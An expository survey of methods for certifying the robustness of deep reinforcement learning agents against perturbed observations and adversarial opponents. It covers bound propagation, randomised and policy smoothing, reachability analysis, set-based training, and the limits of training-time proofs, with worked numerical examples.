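*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) presents CARRL, a method for protecting an agent that estimates the value Q of each action and normally picks the highest. The agent receives a reading that may be wrong by up to ε, so the true state could be anywhere in a small box around it. CARRL calculates a lower limit on each action's Q over the whole box and picks the action with the highest limit. For example, it would turn rather than go straight if going straight had an estimated value of 0.9 at the reported position but a lower limit of 0.2, while turning had an estimated value of 0.7 and a lower limit of 0.6.

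Finding the exact lowest Q is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. CARRL uses a faster approximation called *bound propagation*, which carries limits through the network layer by layer.

The simplest version gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value, but these limits can be very loose. Suppose a reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons copy it, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. CARRL avoids this error by writing the limits as linear functions of the original readings, so the two copies cancel.

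Some looseness remains because of the network's activation functions. A ReLU neuron outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph bends at 0. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, CARRL replaces the bent graph with two straight lines, a lower bound of 0.75z and an upper bound of 0.75z + 0.75. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but these bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.75. This slack can build up over many neurons and layers.

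CARRL derives a linear lower bound on Q, so the worst case within the box of possible true readings is easy to find. If the bound is 2 + 3x₁ − x₂ and each reading can be off by up to 0.1, the worst case is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 below the bound's value at the reported readings.

Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that had to pass another moving agent by choosing among 11 headings. Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control. Collisions became less frequent as they raised ε, but above about 0.1 the robot tended to move away from the other agent and never reach its goal. They suggest that the box then included states far from the training data, where the network's estimates of Q were wrong.

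The proof does not guarantee most of the improvement seen in these tests. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, random errors of up to 0.25 cut the score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180. But CARRL used ε = 0.05, so the true state often lay outside the box that the guarantee covers.

The guarantee also covers only the network's estimate of future reward. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) prove a limit on how much worse CARRL's choice can be than the best action for the true state in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the work. If no action's Q can exceed 0.9 in the box and the chosen action's Q is at least 0.6, the loss is at most 0.3. This holds for the real task only if the network has learned Q correctly. Even a correct Q does not account for later interference, so the certificate for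 one decision does not cover an attacker who attacks again at the next.

For sensors with normally distributed error, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. This gives little protection over a long episode. If each step has an independent 5% chance of an error larger than ε, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is only 0.6%.

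### From single decisions to whole episodes

If no allowed false reading can change any of the agent's actions, its return cannot change either. But this argument fails if even one action is uncertified. In a 200-step episode, an agent might tolerate changes of 0.05 in its readings at 199 steps but only 0.001 at the remaining step, and the certificate for the whole episode would then cover changes only up to 0.001. This argument also cannot apply to a robot with continuous motor commands, since almost any change in its readings changes the commands slightly.

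*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and whole episodes using *randomised smoothing*, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of its input. The average changes more gradually than the original output, so a small change in the input can only have a limited effect.

To certify one action, CROP rescales the smoothed Q values to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action has value q₁ and the second best has q₂, the best action stays the same for any change of length up to

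r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With q₁ = 0.9, q₂ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1, r is 0.038, measured as the length of the change to the whole input. If an attacker spread that change evenly over an image of 84 × 84 pixels, each pixel could change by only 0.00045, or about a ninth of one brightness level in an ordinary image. More noise smooths the network further but also tends to bring q₁ and q₂ closer together, so the best σ depends on the game.

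For whole episodes, CROP's tightest method is a tree search. It works only in a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results. At each step, the search lists every action that an allowed false reading could cause, then follows each one. The lowest return on any path is the guaranteed minimum, so the certificate can still be useful if the agent makes some mistakes. The number of paths can grow very quickly. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give more than a million, although the search can prune some of them.

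Wu, Li and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods and also attacked them with PGD. For the most robust agents, the certified return equalled the return under attack over a wide range of budgets. At those budgets, the worst case is known, apart from a small statistical uncertainty in the smoothing, and no other attack could do more damage than PGD.

In Pong, however, the tree search could guarantee a non-zero return only for small budgets and little noise. Some agents did equally well under attack but had very different certificates, so an attack alone could not have told them apart. The agents with low certificates may have had weaknesses that PGD missed, or they may just have been harder to certify.

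### Adding noise on purpose

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify a whole episode without checking each action. The agent adds random noise to its own observations, and the tester measures how often it succeeds with the noise but without an attacker. If it succeeds with probability p, then under any allowed attack it still succeeds with probability at least

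Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

B is the attacker's budget for the entire episode, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all readings over all steps.

The formula works because the noise hides the attack. An attacker shifts the readings by a total distance of B, but the agent already copes with random shifts of typical size σ in every reading. If B is small compared with σ, the readings under attack look much like readings the agent often gets by chance. The proofs designed for image classifiers don't apply here, because an attacker can react to everything that has happened so far. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not lower the guarantee, since in the worst case the attacker gains nothing over putting the whole shift B into one number at the first step.

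The guarantee has several conditions:

- The agent must add fresh, independent, normally distributed noise to every reading at every step, in deployment as well as in testing.
- The attacker must choose each change before it sees that step's noise.
- If the agent remembers earlier frames, the attacker can alter each frame when it first arrives but cannot rewrite it afterwards.
- The conditions in deployment must match those in which the tester measured p.

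The tester does not need to know the network's weights or the physics of the environment.

Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time with σ = 0.5, and an attacker changes its readings by a length of 0.05 at every step. Over 100 steps, B = 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so B/σ = 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, the floor is Φ(0.645), or about 0.74. Longer episodes weaken it:

| Steps | B | B/σ | Guaranteed success |
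|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 6% |

The agent may really do much better than 6% after 1,000 steps. The table gives only what the formula can rule out.

The attacker's total budget grows with the square root of the number of readings, just as it does with the number of steps. An attacker that changes each of Ant's 111 readings by 0.15 for 1,000 steps has a total budget B of 0.15 × √111,000, or about 50. To keep B/σ at 1, the robot would have to add noise with a standard deviation σ of 50 to readings that the attacker changes by only 0.15. No robot could walk with that much noise, so policy smoothing can't give a useful floor for the SA-RL and PA-AD attacks on Ant.

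Most tasks have more outcomes than success and failure. In CartPole, the agent earns a point for every step until the pole falls, so its expected return is the sum of its chances of surviving to each step. The tester can apply the formula to each chance and add the results. If the chances for three steps are 99%, 97% and 95%, the expected return is 2.91, and with B/σ = 1 the floor is 0.91 + 0.81 + 0.74 = 2.46.

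The floor also depends on the number of test episodes. After 100 episodes without a failure, the rule of three lets us be 95% confident that p is at least 0.97, so the floor is 81% when B/σ = 1. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, it would be about 99%. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate. That takes little more than an hour on one graphics card in a version of Pong that ends after one point, but few developers could run 10,000 trials on a real robot.

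In one-point Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's certified floor was higher than the average score of an ordinary agent under a real attack with the same budget. This is stronger evidence for a defence than the usual comparison of two agents under the same attack, because no future attack on the smoothed agent within that budget can reverse the result.

Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which did much better than their certified minimums. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because the attacker can predict the agent's average response but not its response to the next random draw of noise.

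Their analysis is tight in one sense, because in a simple one-step game they constructed, an attacker can reduce the agent's performance to exactly the guaranteed value. Any better formula must therefore use some knowledge of the task. Such knowledge could help in a full game of Pong, played to 21 points. The certificate for that game was useless because the formula allows for a single false reading that ruins every later point, whereas in real Pong each point is almost independent of the ones before it.

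Noise also directly harms the performance of agents that can't tolerate much of it. Wu, Li and colleagues found that a σ of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all of their Pong agents, while agents playing Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, could tolerate far more. With σ = 0.03 and B/σ = 1, an attacker who altered every pixel of 84 × 84 frames over 100 steps could change each by about 0.00004, roughly a hundredth of a brightness level.

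*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends this line of work by certifying the exponential utility of the return, a performance measure that can give bad episodes more weight than an ordinary average does. This measure would suit a developer who cares more about rare disasters than about the mean.

### Training agents that are easier to verify

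A developer who knows the equations of motion can calculate where the robot could end up. *Reachability analysis* takes the set of possible starting states and computes a set containing every state the robot could reach at the next step under any allowed sensor error. It repeats this until the end of the episode. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, no allowed attack can cause a collision.

The same sets give a lower bound on the return. Suppose a drone should hover at a fixed height and loses a point for each metre of error. If its height is guaranteed to be within 1 metre of the target at the first step, 0.5 at the second and 0.2 at the third, its return over those steps is at least −1.7. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and each is computed from the one before, so the excess can build up and quickly make the bound useless.

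*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to keep these sets small. Its method passes all the allowed readings through the network together, whereas ordinary adversarial training shows the agent one false reading at a time. The readings are represented as a *zonotope*, a shape defined by a centre and a list of directions in which it can stretch. The simplest example is a box, but a zonotope can also slant to represent two values that rise and fall together.

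The result is a zonotope that contains every action an attacker could cause. Training moves the zonotope's centre towards actions with higher expected reward while penalising its width. One version of the method penalises only this width, while the other also penalises the width of the resulting set of Q values.

Wendl and colleagues could verify their agents for errors up to nine times as large as they could with the other training methods. The tasks were small: moving a drone vertically, balancing a pendulum and steering past an obstacle. The networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Verification also became faster. The table shows the time in seconds that four verification programs needed for the steering task:

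| Agent | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 423 | 130 | failed | failed |
| Set-based training | 2 | 21 | 4 | 1,903 |

All four programs could verify the set-based agent. This matters because Wendl and colleagues used CORA for their own training and floors, so an advantage that appeared only in CORA might have come from tailoring the agent to that program.

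Set-based training is slower. In the steering task, ten rounds took 2.35 seconds with ordinary training, 4.35 with the simpler set-based version and 12.43 with the full one. The simpler version also produced more cautious agents, such as a drone that reached its target height more slowly, and it could do worse than ordinary training when errors were small or absent.

Wendl and colleagues calculated certified floors and ran attacks for the same vertical drone and pendulum agents. Agents trained against particular attacks did better than ordinary agents under those attacks, but their certified floors were no higher. Wendl and colleagues conclude that such training improves an agent only against the attack method used in training. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because a low floor may only mean that the verification program could not find a tight bound. It is still unknown whether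 the training improved the agents' true worst case.

### How large a system can be certified?

Reachability analysis still works best on small systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) has test problems that include a drone described by 12 numbers, with a network of three hidden layers of 64 neurons, over 50 control steps. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a drone described by six numbers, with a network of two hidden layers of 32 neurons. That network learned to imitate a conventional controller, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent. By comparison, the ANYmal controller that Shi and colleagues attacked has inputs that include 208 ground-height measurements, and it carries a memory from step to step.

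Contact between a robot's feet and the ground is another obstacle to certification. Wendl and colleagues trained an agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that withstood random noise and one standard attack better than an ordinary agent. But existing verification programs do not support the simulator's physics, and the paper describes a provable lower bound on performance for such robots as "currently out of reach". For most of the simulated walking robots in research on adversarial policies, then, attacks have provided many upper bounds on worst-case performance, but there are no useful lower bounds.

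Robots that act on camera images have far more inputs. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) compares the computed range of a robot's actions with the widest range an attack could produce within the same limits. With set-based training, the computed range was typically about 16 times as wide as the attack's. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide, a bound so loose that it would rule out almost no behaviour.

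The paper therefore relies on a statistical guarantee for deployment. It measures how far the actions vary in test runs and sets a limit at the 99% level. The guarantee assumes that future runs start under conditions like those tested, but an attacker could choose the remaining 1%. The limit also applies only to the robot's actions, not to whether it completes its task.

Testers who know the equations of motion still need physical tests. A proof about a drone with a mass of 1 kilogram does not cover one that carries an extra battery, unless the model allows for a range of masses. Widening the model to cover more real conditions makes the sets of possible states larger and the guaranteed minimum lower. Smoothing doesn't require the equations, but a tester who measures p in a simulator has certified the agent only for that simulator.

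### Why is it harder to certify against an opponent?

All of these certificates hold only if the attacker's changes stay within a small limit, but an opponent has no such limit. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass, for example, lies down, which moves its joints more than 0.05 from a normal posture.

A tester could compute every action the runner might take in response to any posture the blocker's joints permit, but that set would probably include almost any action, so it would prove nothing. The tester would also have to cover the blocker's physical effects, since the blocker can trip the runner even if its posture does not confuse the runner. Everett and colleagues largely leave opponents out of their work because of the added complexity.

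Certifying the wrong property can be misleading. Gleave and colleagues blinded a runner to the blocker's position, so no change in the blocker's posture could directly alter the runner's actions. The runner would therefore be certified as perfectly robust to changes in that input, yet it usually lost to a normal blocker.

Go has exact rules and no physics to model, but it has far too many possible games for a certificate to cover. If an attacker has 200 possible moves each turn, there are 320 billion possible sequences after only five of its turns, even if the victim always plays the same move in a given position. In very small games, such as Leduc poker, the worst case can be calculated exactly.

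Another option is to limit how much control the attacker has. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who has only partial control over the other agent, which gives an opponent attack something like a budget. An invented case shows how this can lead to a floor. Suppose a robot succeeds with probability p beside a normal partner, and an intruder takes over the partner's controls at each step with a small probability δ, independently of everything else. Over T steps, the intruder never gets control with probability (1 − δ)ᵀ, and the episode then goes exactly as it would have without an attack. The robot therefore succeeds with probability at least

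p(1 − δ)ᵀ

With p = 0.95 and 100 steps, the lower bound is 86% if δ is 0.1%, 35% if δ is 1% and almost zero if δ is 10%. The bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every takeover is fatal. Proving a tighter bound would require showing that the robot can recover from some takeovers, which again means covering everything an opponent might do.

### Proofs about training are not proofs about an agent

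Liu and colleagues also propose a provable defence against opponents, and *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes one for two-player games. Both defences train the victim. In a zero-sum game, such training ideally produces an equilibrium policy, which no opponent can exploit. A theorem that training converges to a robust policy would be valuable, because ordinary self-play can cycle through policies without converging. But it would not be a certificate for the network that a developer is about to deploy.

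Suppose a theorem guarantees that after n rounds of training, an agent's exploitability is at most 100/√n percentage points, which would be 1 point after 10,000 rounds. If the proof assumes that each round finds the best possible opponent, the developer has to check whether every round did. Timbers and colleagues found that learned opponents in poker can fall well short of the best possible one. If the training relied on such opponents, the theorem would no longer guarantee the 1-point limit.

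The experimental evidence for these defences is also separate from the theorems. *PATROL* reports that its agents did better than those from earlier training methods, both under attack and in normal play. That is a good reason to try the method, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of performance. Such a guarantee for a particular trained agent would require calculating or bounding its exploitability directly. For games too large for that calculation, a developer who uses either defence still has to freeze the trained agent and attack it.
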